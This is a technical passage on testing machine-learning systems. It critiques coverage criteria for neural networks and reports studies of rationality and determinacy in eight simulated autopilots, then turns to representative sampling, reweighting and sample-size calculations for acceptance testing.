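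T-way coverage guarantees that if some combination of at most t values makes the system fail regardless of the other factors, at least one test in the suite will trigger the failure, though the oracle must be able to detect it.

A t-way test suite can miss failures that occur only when more than t particular values are combined. A pairwise suite of 30 tests contains at most 30 × 120 = 3,600 of the 7,680 triples, so it misses more than half of them. This is often acceptable in ordinary software, because most known faults need only one or two particular settings to appear. There is less reason to expect failures of a neural network to need so few, because its output usually depends on all of its inputs at once.

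Neural networks also weaken the guarantee by failing irregularly. Suppose a camera network misses one pedestrian in five in fog at night. The suite may test that pair of conditions only once, and the test will then pass four times out of five, so the tester learns very little about the pair despite having covered it. Running each test many times, with different pedestrians and backgrounds, would help, but the evidence would then come from the repetition rather than the combinatorial design.

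Continuous values cause another gap. A tester who wants four values for speed must choose four speeds or divide the range into four bands, and a system that passes at 50 km/h may still fail at 57 km/h. A plain table of factors also omits the order of events. A car that cuts in and then brakes has the same two entries as one that brakes and then cuts in, although the first is usually much more dangerous. Testers can add order as another factor, but the number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of events, and five events already have 120.

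Wiesbrock objects instead that a test suite chosen this way does not reflect how often each situation occurs, so it cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

### Coverage inside the network

Starting in 2017, researchers looked for an equivalent of code coverage that measures a network's neurons instead of its code. *DeepXplore* introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output rises above a threshold in at least one test. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as the counterpart of covering every statement in a program. In each of the fifteen networks that *DeepXplore* examined, ten inputs executed all the code but activated at most 34% of the neurons. In the three networks that classified everyday photographs, they activated at most 1.5%.

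The researchers took this as evidence that neuron coverage is a much better measure than code coverage. The result shows that full neuron coverage is harder to reach, but not that a test set that reaches it is good. Neuron coverage requires only that each unit be on at least once, which two or three inputs could in principle achieve while leaving nearly all combinations of on and off untried.

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reviews the later, stricter DeepGauge criteria of 2018, which start from the range of outputs each neuron produced in training. One criterion divides that range into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. Others count the neurons whose outputs fall outside that range during testing. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes two proposals that are more ambitious. DeepCover adapts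 modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), and DeepCT applies combinatorial testing to the neurons of each layer.

The simplest adaptation of MC/DC treats neuron a in one layer as a condition and neuron b in the next layer as the decision. To cover the pair, a tester needs two inputs between which a changes from off to on, every other neuron in a's layer stays the same, and b changes too. Two ordinary photographs almost never differ in exactly one neuron of a layer, so the tester usually has to construct the inputs. DeepCT is hard to scale because a layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, each with four on-off combinations, which makes about two million combinations to cover.

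Several groups then tested whether higher coverage goes with finding more faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) correlated the coverage of subsets of test inputs with the number of faults each subset revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier comparison and confirmed that tests generated to raise coverage uncover fewer defects than tests generated by following the network's gradients, which show how to change an input to cause an error. But retraining on the gradient-based tests did not repair the defects that the coverage-based tests had uncovered, so the two methods were finding partly different defects.

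*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), by contrast, reports a significant positive correlation, in every model studied, between failures and coverage of certain "critical pathways" through the network. However, the study used this measure to locate faults, and it covers only selected pathways. A high value suggests that the tests have reached a part of the network linked to failures, which is useful for debugging but doesn't show how much of the network's behaviour remains untested.

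Nearly all of this work used image classifiers. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) studied language models, from small ones such as BERT to a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. They altered test sentences and separated the alterations that caused wrong answers from the harmless ones. If coverage were sensitive to errors, the harmful alterations should have added clearly more of it, but the difference was 0.32%. The error-causing inputs added coverage mostly because they were new. Using coverage to guide test generation increased the yield of error-causing inputs by only a few per cent.

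Coverage did better as a measure of variety. It rose with the spread of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and with the balance between categories in 30 of 33. This makes it useful, though a tester who has labelled the inputs can check the balance by counting how many fall in each category.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a review by Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), questions whether these experiments measure the right thing, arguing that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different properties. A test set made entirely of adversarial examples reveals many faults but may cover very little, just as a single test can crash a program while executing few of its lines. The review is right that adversarial examples alone are a poor standard for judging coverage. But developers use coverage to decide whether to stop testing, and if the figure bears so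 little relation to the faults found, it gives them no good reason to stop.

Kim and colleagues mainly criticize a 2023 criterion called neural coverage, or NLC, which measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. It violates monotonicity, the requirement that adding tests never lowers coverage. If two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set includes both original tests. NLC's inventors proposed ignoring any test that would lower the coverage, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. If the ±5 tests come first, the tester keeps all four and gets 62.5, but if the ±10 tests come first, the tester discards the others and gets 100. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower the coverage by up to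 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so no value shows that testing is complete.

Researchers continue to propose new coverage criteria, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists examples up to 2024. On current evidence, a high score on any of the established criteria only weakly supports a claim that a system is safe.

### Failures that repeat

Because of these difficulties, many researchers report how many failures a method finds instead of how much it covers. This count is misleading when the failures are duplicates.

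DoppelTest generates driving tests in which the autopilot under test controls every vehicle in the scene. According to Li and colleagues, it produced 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in accidents, but only 4 of those accidents were distinct. The other 48 came from test cases logically equivalent to those 4, differing only in objects that didn't affect how the car should drive.

An accident rate of 52 in 330, or 16%, therefore depends heavily on how often the generator repeated scenarios. The accident count is also a poor measure of progress. If one of the four problems caused 40 of the 52 accidents, fixing it would cut the total by more than three quarters but leave the other three problems in place. Passing scenarios can repeat too. A hundred copies of one easy scenario are not a hundred independent trials, so the statistical bounds for clean runs do not apply to them in the usual way.

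Removing duplicates requires a rule for when two failures are the same. *scenoRITA* (2021) automatically groups collisions by features such as location, the type and size of the object hit, and the type of collision, so the same mistake at two different junctions counts twice. *Dynasto* (2026) compares the relative positions and speeds of the two vehicles over the last eight time steps before the collision, which gives 24 numbers for each crash. Two crashes count as one if their numbers are close enough, and the researchers set the threshold using about 100 scenarios they had sorted by hand. Two cut-ins with slightly different sideways offsets may still count as separate failures.

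Neither rule directly identifies the cause of a failure, and changing the threshold would change how many failures count as distinct. Comparing two test methods by that number is fair only if the same rule applies to both.

Near-copies do have a use after a repair. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) creates them deliberately. It extracts the pattern behind one failure, such as a conflict between the car's route and another vehicle's, and a language model proposes versions with different weather, routes or road users. Fixed rules turn the proposals into runnable scenarios, and the researchers check, using simulation records and by hand, that the original cause is still present. A developer can rerun all the versions after each software update to see whether the fault has come back in a slightly different form.

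## When passing a hard test does not imply passing an easy one

Testers who can rank cases by difficulty would like to run only the hardest ones. Engineers do this with many other machines. For example, if a computer meets its deadlines with as many tasks as it will ever have to handle, they don't test it at half the load. Sifakis states the assumption as "if it can handle the worst, it can handle the best". This assumption often fails for driving software, as Li and colleagues found when they tested eight autopilots in simulation in 2025.

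### Rationality

Suppose a car is about to merge onto a main road. A second car is approaching on that road, d₁ metres before the merge point, and a third is standing still d₂ metres beyond it. The merging car passes the test if it waits for the second car to go by, or if it merges ahead of the second car and stops before reaching the third. Increasing either distance gives the merging car more room.

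Li and colleagues define difficulty by the set of safe responses. Case t is at least as hard as case t′ if every safe way of driving in t would also be safe in t′. Moving the approaching car from 60 to 100 metres away makes the case easier in this sense, because any merge that was safe at 60 metres is still safe at 100. An autopilot is rational if, whenever t is at least as hard as t′,

pass(t) implies pass(t′).

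An autopilot that has passed a harder case does not need much intelligence to pass an easier one, since repeating the same manoeuvre would work. It can fail the easier case only by driving differently, which is quite possible because it works out a new response to each situation.

The name comes from a principle in AI research that a system will take an action if it knows the action will achieve its goal. Sifakis's broader 2026 account of rationality also requires a system to choose the best permitted option and to treat logically equivalent situations alike.

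### Determinacy

A second assumption concerns the states that a car passes through during a test. If it brakes from 20 m/s and stops before an obstacle, a tester would like to count that run as a test of every combination of speed and distance along the way. Let q₀, …, qₙ be the successive states of the car and s₀, …, sₙ those of its surroundings. The autopilot is determinate if, for every i,

drive(q₀; s₀, …, sₙ) = q₀, …, qₙ implies drive(qᵢ; sᵢ, …, sₙ) = qᵢ, …, qₙ.

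This condition means that a car restarted partway through a manoeuvre completes it as it did before. Braking at a constant rate satisfies it. At 5 m/s², a car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. After 17.5 metres it has slowed to 15 m/s and has 22.5 metres left, the same distance it would need if it started braking at 15 m/s.

Determinism is a different property, which requires the same situation to always produce the same response. A car that tosses a coin to decide whether to merge or wait is not deterministic, but it can still be determinate if each manoeuvre, once chosen, continues in the same way from every point along it.

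An autopilot can lack determinacy even after its known sources of randomness are removed. In 2024, Li and colleagues tested four autopilots after removing the sources they had identified. They fixed the random seed in one and a randomly varying "aggression" setting in another, switched off multithreading in a third, and made the fourth's modules run in strict order. Three of the four still braked differently when restarted partway through a stop.

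### The eight autopilots

Four of the autopilots tested in 2025 are modular, with separate components for tasks such as planning a route and controlling the car. Autoware and Baidu's Apollo are large open-source projects, and the other two come with the driving simulators Carla and LGSVL. The remaining four (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive) are end-to-end AI systems, which learn the whole task from sensor data to driving. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025), Li, Sifakis and colleagues adapted the earlier tests to these systems, which they describe as cheaper to develop but less deterministic.

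Each autopilot faced four types of situation: merging at a yield sign, changing lanes, crossing a junction with yield signs, and crossing one with traffic lights. The testers varied the two distances around the smallest values at which the car could still go ahead safely, given its acceleration and brakes. In the 2024 runs, the distances ranged from 0 to 320 metres in steps of 40, with finer steps wherever the car switched from waiting to going.

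A rational autopilot would wait at short distances and go ahead at long ones, with a single boundary between the two. Li and colleagues found four ways that autopilots depart from this pattern. In a transition failure, the car crashes or breaks a rule near the boundary. In an irrational safety failure, it goes ahead safely in a harder case but fails in an easier one. In irrational overcaution, it goes ahead safely in the harder case but waits needlessly in the easier one. In an overall failure, it mishandles the situation at every distance tried for a given starting position and speed.

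| Autopilot | Merge | Lane change | Yield-sign junction | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | transition 0.8%, overcaution 12.7% | transition 29.4%, irrational 3.9% | transition 55.4% | transition 27.9% |
| Autoware | transition 18.0% | never moves over | transition 38.8% | transition 16.7% |
| Carla | transition 9.0% | transition 17.5%, never moves over from 2 of 4 starts | transition 47.5% | never goes from 2 of 4 starts |
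| LGSVL | transition 31.5% | transition 10.5% | transition 58.1% | unsafe from every start |
| InterFuser | transition 5.1%, irrational 1.7% | transition 12.5%, irrational 3.8% | transition 65.5% | transition 6.7% |
| MILE | transition 9.5% | never moves over | transition 60.3% | transition 16.0%, irrational 7.3% |
| Transfuser | transition 6.8%, irrational 4.2% | never moves over | transition 71.5% | never goes |
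| LMDrive | transition 2.5%, irrational 4.9% | never moves over | overall failure | overall failure |

The figure for Autoware at yield signs comes from the 2024 counts. The 61.2% printed in 2025 is the share of cases Autoware passed.

Transition failures are by far the most common, reaching 71.5% of cases for Transfuser at yield-sign junctions. This figure does not estimate how often Transfuser would fail at real junctions, because the testers deliberately concentrated their cases where the car switches from waiting to going. An autopilot with a more irregular boundary between the two also gets more test cases. In the 2024 lane changes, Apollo faced 2,688 cases and Autoware only 381.

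The failure criteria were also strict. At a yield-sign junction, a case counts as a failure if two cars are in the 24-metre crossing zone at once, or if the car under test stops inside it. Apollo's 55.4% failure rate comes from 500 such violations and no collisions. Other results were more serious. LGSVL's autopilot was involved in 495 collisions in 1,569 merging cases.

Irrational safety failures are rarer, but they undermine the method more because they occur in cases that a tester has reason to skip. All four AI systems had them, at rates of 1.7% to 7.3% in the situations where they appeared. Apollo was the only modular autopilot that did, at 3.9% in lane changes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI systems because the 2024 test setup gave the modular autopilots positions and speeds from the simulator, whereas an end-to-end system has to work them out from sensor data. A system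 could also fail an easier case by chance, so a tester needs to repeat both cases before calling the system irrational.

### What counts as passing the harder case

Li and colleagues conclude that five of the eight autopilots, Apollo and the four AI systems, are irrational. If we take the assumption literally, all eight are irrational, because a transition failure is also a failure in an easier case.

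In one scenario, Apollo merges from a standstill onto an 80 km/h road that is clear for at least 90 metres beyond the merge point. When an approaching car is 85 metres away, Apollo waits. At 95 metres, it merges safely. At 90 metres, it pulls out late and hits the side of the other car. Apollo passed the harder case at 85 metres by waiting, and it could have passed at 90 metres the same way.

Passing a test by waiting is therefore little evidence of how a car will behave when it has slightly more room. Testers can use a narrower version of rationality, which requires a car that goes ahead safely in one case to do so whenever it has at least as much room. Three of the eight autopilots satisfy this version, but they do not necessarily drive well. Autoware stayed in its lane in all 381 lane-change cases, which is consistent but useless when the car needs to change lanes.

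Apollo can also be too cautious with a distant car when it would merge ahead of a nearer one. When it approached the merge at 15 m/s, it usually went ahead of a car 65 to 80 metres away, waited for one 90 to 150 metres away, and went ahead of one 160 metres away. In these 2024 runs, Li and colleagues also had Apollo drive the approaching car. At the middle distances, that car had time to shift sideways within its lane and pass first. At the shorter distances, it did not have time, so it stopped and let the merging car in.

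By their own definition, the middle distances were not clearly easier, because the approaching car behaved differently and a way of merging that was safe at 70 metres might have been unsafe at 120. Their 2025 definition avoids this problem by fixing the movements of the other cars in advance. But the 12.7% figure for Apollo reflects the older pattern, so it is better evidence that two Apollo cars interact oddly than that one of them is irrational. The same problem will arise in any test where the surrounding traffic reacts, because changing one distance can change how all the cars behave.

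### Braking and accelerating from halfway

Only LGSVL's autopilot braked determinately, and none of the eight accelerated determinately.

Apollo needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. Once it has slowed to 15 m/s, it needs another 20.4 metres, but if it starts braking at 15 m/s, it needs 31.7 metres. So a tester who restarted the car partway through a successful stop would see it hit the obstacle. In the same comparison, Autoware needs 29.8 metres instead of 23.6, and Carla's autopilot needs 15.8 instead of 13.8. The gap grows with speed. Li and colleagues found that Apollo needs 26.0 metres more when it starts braking at 27.5 m/s than when it has slowed to that speed from 30 m/s. For Autoware, the difference is 22.1 metres.

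This happens because these autopilots apply the brakes gradually. Apollo's deceleration starts at zero and rises by at most 4 m/s² each second to a maximum of 6 m/s², which takes 1.5 seconds. A car that starts braking at 15 m/s travels about 20 metres in that time, whereas a car that started braking at 20 m/s is already braking fully when it slows to 15 m/s.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because real brakes can't reach full force instantly, and passengers would be uncomfortable if they did. The two cars travelling at 15 m/s are also in different states, since one is braking hard and the other isn't. If testers recorded deceleration along with position and speed, much of the discrepancy would probably disappear, although they would then have one more variable to cover. The one exception, LGSVL's autopilot, is a poor model to copy, because in the 2024 calculations it stops from 20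 m/s in about 5.5 metres, which requires a deceleration of nearly four times gravity.

The acceleration results include a collision. Carla's autopilot approached a yield-sign junction at 5.0 m/s from 11.05 metres away, with another car 27.6 metres from the crossing zone and a stationary car 12.6 metres beyond it. It accelerated through and stopped safely. On the way, after travelling 2.7 metres, it had reached 6.3 m/s and the other car was 20.75 metres away. When the testers started a new run from exactly that state, the autopilot accelerated more gently and collided with the other car inside the zone.

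A real car could get into this second situation without having been through the first, for example if a parked lorry had hidden the other car until then. A tester who saw the car pass the first run would learn nothing about how it would handle the second situation.

### Research autopilots and commercial robotaxis

None of the eight systems is a commercial robotaxi. The modular systems tested were Apollo 8.0, Autoware.universe 1.0, Carla 0.9.15 and LGSVL 2021.3, and the last two are autopilots built into simulators. Li and colleagues anticipate the objection that companies build their autopilots with much more care. They reply that their results agree with observations of real autonomous vehicles. This is a weak answer because those observations concern safety in general, not whether passing hard cases implies passing easy ones.

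Waymo's low rate of injury crashes shows how often failures occur in ordinary traffic on the streets where the company operates. A car could have a very good record there and still fail in a few narrow ranges of speed and distance that seldom come up. The record would still be valid evidence about that traffic, but passes in hard simulated cases would add less to that evidence than they appear to.

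### Checking for consistency

Metamorphic testing, which compares the results of related cases, is useful when the tester doesn't know the right answer. For example, a programmer who can't work out the sine of 1.234 by hand can still check that a program gives the same result for 1.234 and for π − 1.234. If the two results differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong.

For a driving system, the simplest relation is that the outcome should stay the same when a change makes no logical difference. For example, testers can rotate the scene on the map or add a car that should not matter. Li and colleagues placed LMDrive at the entrance to a merge with another car 35 metres from the merge point, and it merged ahead of that car. When they added a second car 45 metres away, behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass, even though the gap it had used before was still there. There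 was no collision, so a test that checked only for crashes would have missed the change.

Rationality gives a different kind of relation, in which the second case is easier than the first rather than equivalent to it. If the car went ahead safely with 60 metres of room, it should also do so with 80. The tester can check this without knowing the smallest safe distance, which depends on acceleration and braking figures that are hard to measure exactly.

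The tester has to be right about which changes matter. An extra car in a neighbouring lane is irrelevant if it stays there, but a careful driver might reasonably slow down if it seemed about to move over. Metamorphic tests also can't detect a system that is consistently wrong. At traffic lights, LGSVL's autopilot began to cross on green, then stopped in the middle of the junction when the light turned yellow. It did this at every distance the testers tried from starting speeds of up to 15 m/s. Comparing those runs with one another would not reveal the fault, but an ordinary oracle with a rule against stopping in the junction catches it.

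### How many tests the two properties save

In the situations that Li and colleagues study, four numbers define a test case: the distance of the car under test from the conflict point, its speed, and the distances d₁ and d₂. Suppose a tester uses 10 starting distances, 16 speeds, and 65 values each for d₁ and d₂ (0 to 320 metres in steps of 5). Testing every combination would take 10 × 16 × 65 × 65 = 676,000 cases.

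If the autopilot is rational, the tester can replace the 4,225 combinations of d₁ and d₂ with the hardest one in which going ahead is still safe. A pass there covers every case with at least as much room. If the autopilot is also determinate, the tester needs only the longest starting distance, because the car passes through the shorter ones. That leaves 16 cases, one for each speed.

Li and colleagues also show how to cover speeds that weren't tested. They assume that a car that starts faster reaches the conflict point sooner and at a higher speed. Under that assumption, a car starting at any speed between two tested ones can handle the situation if the approaching car is at least as far away as the slower start requires and the stationary car is at least as far away as the faster start requires. This leaves out some cases that the car could handle, but the tester can calculate their share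 and reduce it by testing more speeds. The method gives a real coverage figure, which is rare in this field, but only for these simple situations and for autopilots with the required properties.

In practice, testers know the hardest safe case only approximately, so they try several cases around it. Even without an estimate, rationality would let a tester trace the whole boundary between waiting and going for one starting distance and speed with at most 129 tests instead of 4,225, because each result would rule out a full row or column of the grid.

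If a system is not rational, a pass at the boundary covers only the case the tester ran. Even running all 676,000 cases would not be enough, because a failure can lie between two points on the grid. Apollo collided at 90 metres but was safe at 85 and 95, so the failure range was less than 10 metres wide, and a tester using 20-metre steps would have missed it.

Checking that a system is rational before relying on that works well for rejecting bad systems. If irrational failures make up 1.7% of the supposedly easy cases, a random sample of 100 has an 82% chance of including at least one, and at 7.3% a failure is almost certain to appear. But a sample of 300 without a failure shows only, with 95% confidence, that such failures make up at most about 1% of the easy cases. To support a claim anywhere near 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, the tester would have to run an enormous number of the easy cases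 that worst-case testing was supposed to make unnecessary. For a black box, rationality is therefore about as hard to establish as safety itself.

### Designing autopilots for testing

When Li and colleagues call for testable autopilots, they mean above all rational and determinate ones.

Determinacy is the easier of the two. The developer writes one rule that computes the car's next state from its current state and surroundings, and applies it at every step. Restarting the car partway then changes nothing, because the rule does not depend on how the car got there. The rule can be a hand-written formula or a neural network with no memory, if the network's input includes everything relevant, such as the current deceleration. Determinacy alone is therefore not a reason to avoid using AI to drive.

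Rationality is harder to obtain from a neural network than from a conventional planner. A conventional planner can follow the rule "go if d₁ and d₂ both exceed their minimum values", so increasing a distance can never change its decision from go to wait. An end-to-end system has no such explicit rule, and Li and colleagues find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee that it behaves as if it had one. In 2024 they argued for limiting AI to perception and leaving driving decisions to traditional software.

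That would help, but it would not make the whole car rational, because the planner acts on estimated distances. If the perception network estimates 90 metres correctly but outputs 50 metres when the true distance is 100, the car may merge at 90 metres and wait at 100, even if the planner has no faults. The 2024 tests could not reveal such errors, because the simulator supplied the positions.

Sifakis suggested in 2026 that explicit knowledge inside the system might make up for some of the missing guarantees. In his proposed architecture, an agent keeps its goals, rules and values in a long-term memory that testers can inspect, and separate modules use them to make decisions. He calls this "merely a potential avenue, not a proven solution". Results from the eight autopilots give the idea some support, since irrational safety failures appeared in all four end-to-end systems but only one of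 the four modular ones. However, that modular system, Apollo, failed even though its developers had written down explicit limits for acceleration and braking. A developer who wants a rational autopilot has to make rationality a separate requirement and check for it after every software change.

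## Sampling situations as often as they occur

Testers who rank cases by difficulty hope to show that a system never fails within some range of conditions. Wiesbrock thinks this is the wrong aim for a neural network, because a network will always fail on some inputs. When ordinary software fails a test, a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it. A network has no such line, and retraining it on the failed input may change its answers to many others. A customer may be quite satisfied with a network that misclassifies one image in 10,000, but needs to know how often it fails in use. Wiesbrock argues that this can be measured only with a test set in which situations appear as often as they do in real use.

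Counting faults is a poor substitute for sampling situations as often as they occur, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Zhao therefore separates debug testing, which looks for faults to repair, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often the system will fail once people use it.

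Wiesbrock's premise fits an image classifier better than a whole car. Apollo's developers could in principle correct the planning rule that made the car pull out late at 90 metres. One such collision also refutes a claim that the car always merges safely.

### Cats, dogs and reweighting

In Wiesbrock's example, a company promises a German customer that its classifier will label 90% of photographs of cats and dogs correctly. The classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 photographs of cats and 100 of dogs, and reports 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs, and reports 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so a test with photographs in those proportions would give 90.7%.

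Neither tester has to start again. Each can calculate the accuracy for cats and dogs separately and weight the two figures by the real proportions:

4/7 × 95% + 3/7 × 85% = 90.7%.

Reweighting corrects the average, but the result is less precise than one from a representative test set of the same size.

| Cats | Dogs | Plain accuracy | Reweighted accuracy | 95% margin after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
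| 900 | 100 | 94% | 90.7% | ±3.1 points |
| 100 | 900 | 86% | 90.7% | ±2.6 points |
| 571 | 429 | 90.7% | 90.7% | ±1.8 points |

The first tester has the widest margin because only 100 photographs determine the figure for dogs, which makes up three sevenths of the result. If the test set had no dogs, reweighting would be impossible. Even the narrowest of the three margins is too wide to confirm that accuracy is above 90%.

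The correct weights also depend on where the customer uses the classifier. Wiesbrock takes them from the number of animals in Germany, but a street camera probably records far more dogs than cats. If it recorded nine dogs for every cat, 86% would be the right figure.

A tester who knows the weights can do slightly better than copying the real proportions. Neyman allocation, a standard method in survey statistics, gives each class a number of tests proportional to its share of real use multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. Here, that means 449 cats and 551 dogs. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) recommends this method, but its printed formula uses the variance instead of the standard deviation, and with that formula the gain over real proportions disappears.

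### Building a model of real use

Nobody publishes how often a train meets a given combination of track, signal, weather and traffic, whereas the number of cats and dogs is easy to look up. Wiesbrock's solution is a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON), which attaches a probability to every class of situation in an ontology of the operational design domain. He demonstrates it on his ontology for obstacle detection on driverless trains.

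The tester first divides the operational design domain into classes, as in a classification tree. In the example, a railway track has three to seven sections, each with a length class, a curvature class and a direction. Each combination of these is an abstract test case. With four length classes, four curvature classes and two directions, a track of five sections has more than 33 million combinations, so nobody could set their probabilities one by one.

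Instead, the tester specifies how often each value of a variable occurs, regardless of the other variables. This is the variable's marginal distribution. For example, each season has a probability of one quarter, and curves go left and right equally often. Wind speeds in Germany follow a Weibull distribution, from which a program can calculate how often strong winds occur.

The tester then describes how the values depend on one another. Some dependencies are logical, such as "no snow when it is warm". Others are rough functions. For example, temperature rises towards midday and falls again, and high-speed lines have longer sections and gentler curves than urban ones.

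An algorithm combines these descriptions into a joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination. Suppose 60% of track sections are on urban lines and 40% are on high-speed lines, and half of all sections have sharp curves. If the tester says that sharp curves are associated with urban lines, the algorithm looks for the joint distribution that departs least from this relation while keeping these proportions. This is an optimal transport problem.

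| Line | Curve | Closest possible relation | No relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | Sharp | 50% | 30% |
| Urban | Gentle | 10% | 30% |
| High-speed | Sharp | 0% | 20% |
| High-speed | Gentle | 40% | 20% |

A noise setting lets the tester choose a table between these two extremes. The tester should check the result, because the stated totals may conflict with the rule. If it snows 40% of the time but is cold only 30% of the time, every table with those totals includes some snow in warm weather.

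The completed model is a Bayesian network, a diagram without loops in which each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables it depends on. In Wiesbrock's method, the program recalculates these tables when a tester splits one class into two. Testers who wrote the tables by hand would have to revise many of them after such a split.

To produce a test case, the program samples a type of line, then the number of sections, and then a length and curvature for each section, given the type of line. It replaces each class with a number picked uniformly at random from its range, so a "fast" train (50 to 150 km/h) might travel at 87 km/h. A simulator then turns the description into images for the detector.

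### The uniformity hypothesis

Drawing numbers evenly within a class assumes that all test cases in the class have the same probability of failure, which Wiesbrock calls the uniformity hypothesis. The version used for ordinary software is stricter and requires any two cases in a class to be equally good at revealing a given error. Wiesbrock tells testers to keep dividing classes until equal failure rates seem likely, but concedes that this can hardly be done systematically. He argues that any approximation of real use is better than none.

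Testers would not need the hypothesis if they could draw values within each class as often as they occur, because the average failure rate would then be right even if the rate varied within the class. Suppose most "fast" trains travel at about 140 km/h, where the detector misses more obstacles. Drawing speeds evenly from 50 to 150 km/h would then understate the failure rate. Splitting the class at 100 km/h would help if the tester knows how often trains exceed that speed.

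The train model is a demonstration that leaves out some dependencies that matter for safety. For example, its cars don't slow down as they approach a level crossing, although Wiesbrock notes that real cars typically do. Test cases drawn from the model would probably contain too many near-collisions, so a failure rate measured on them would not match the rate on a real line.

### Representative and combinatorial test sets compared

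In one of two experiments, Wiesbrock and Großmann tested an object detector on COCO, a standard collection of photographs of everyday scenes. They compared random samples with two-, three- and four-way combinatorial test sets. The more factors they combined, the less the test set resembled the original collection. They conclude that combinatorial sets cannot reproduce the developer's accuracy figure.

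The other experiment used a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians in photographs. The developer reported an accuracy of about 95.5%. Test sets spread evenly over the classes gave a clearly different figure. Sets that matched only the marginal distributions came much closer to the developer's figure, and it made little difference whether the researchers took these distributions from the data or estimated them from public statistics and their own experience. Adding estimated dependencies brought the result closer still. The group's fuller account, *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems* (Grube, Massah and colleagues, 2024), also concludes that the make-up of the test set significantly influences the measured performance.

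This is encouraging because rough estimates of the marginal distributions removed much of the error. However, the researchers selected the pedestrian test sets from the training data and treated the developer's figure as correct. The experiment therefore shows that a rough model can reproduce the statistics of a data set, but not that it can predict accuracy on a real street. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) points out that an ordinary accuracy figure assumes that the test set represents real use. If the developer's data contained too few people in dark clothing, a method that reproduced the developer's figure would reproduce the resulting error.

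Combinatorial testing is still useful for finding weaknesses. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, used it on handwritten digits to choose test sets that stress a model. A model should be less accurate on a test set that does this well than in ordinary use. Reweighting the results can give an estimate of accuracy in real use if the test set includes every important class.

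### When to stop testing

A representative test also needs a size and a pass mark. Suppose a contract allows an obstacle detector to fail in at most 1% of situations (p₀), and the developer expects it to fail in 0.5% (p₁). The tester runs n test cases and accepts the detector if at most c of them fail. If the cases are independent draws from the operating distribution and the true failure rate is p, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution with mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)).

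The tester wants to limit two risks. One is the risk α, called the significance level, of rejecting a detector that is as good as the developer expects. The other is the risk β of accepting a detector whose failure rate is right at the limit. Statisticians call 1 − β the power of the test. For large n, the binomial distribution is close to a normal distribution, so the pass mark has to satisfy both

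c = np₁ + z_α√(np₁(1 − p₁)) and

c = np₀ − z_β√(np₀(1 − p₀)).

Here z_α and z_β are the numbers of standard deviations that leave probabilities α and β in one tail. Setting the two expressions equal gives Wiesbrock's formula for the number of tests:

n = ((z_α√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + z_β√(p₀(1 − p₀))) / (p₀ − p₁))².

If both risks are 5%, both z values are 1.645, and the formula gives n ≈ 3,130 and c ≈ 22. The tester runs 3,130 cases and accepts the detector if no more than 22 fail. That limit is a failure rate of 0.7%, stricter than the contract's 1%, because a bad detector may do well in the test by chance.

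The zero-failure bound supports the same 1% limit with only about 300 tests, but a detector that fails 0.5% of the time would pass all of them only 22% of the time. The longer procedure requires ten times as many tests but almost always accepts such a detector.

The size of the test depends heavily on how far the system beats the limit. If the detector's true failure rate is 0.9%, the tester needs about 102,000 cases to keep both risks at 5%. Confirming that the cat and dog classifier beats 90% takes about 18,500 photographs. If the limit is one failure in a million and the true rate is half that, the test needs about 32 million cases.

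The pass mark needs as much care as the number of tests. Wiesbrock and Großmann give an example where the claimed failure rate is 5%, plus or minus half a percentage point. They require 9,326 tests and allow 513 failures. But 513 is 5.5% of 9,326, so a system that fails 5.5% of the time would pass about half the time. They meant to limit that chance to 20%, which would require allowing only about 494 failures.

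Repeated tests on similar inputs can also make n misleading. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports 267 usable test runs with three language models that extract chemical hazard statements from web pages. The runs involved only nine chemicals, so the paper puts the effective number of independent tests between 9 and 267.

In *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026) avoid the formula by resampling their test results 1,000 times to estimate a 95% interval for performance. They divide the distance between the average and the required minimum by the distance between the average and the lower end of the interval. A ratio above 1 means that the whole interval lies above the minimum. They applied the method to one system that estimates free deck space on oil platforms and another that detects card fraud.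 Four practitioners found the method suitable, which is evidence about its usability but doesn't show whether the systems it approves go on to perform well.

### Using evidence from before the test

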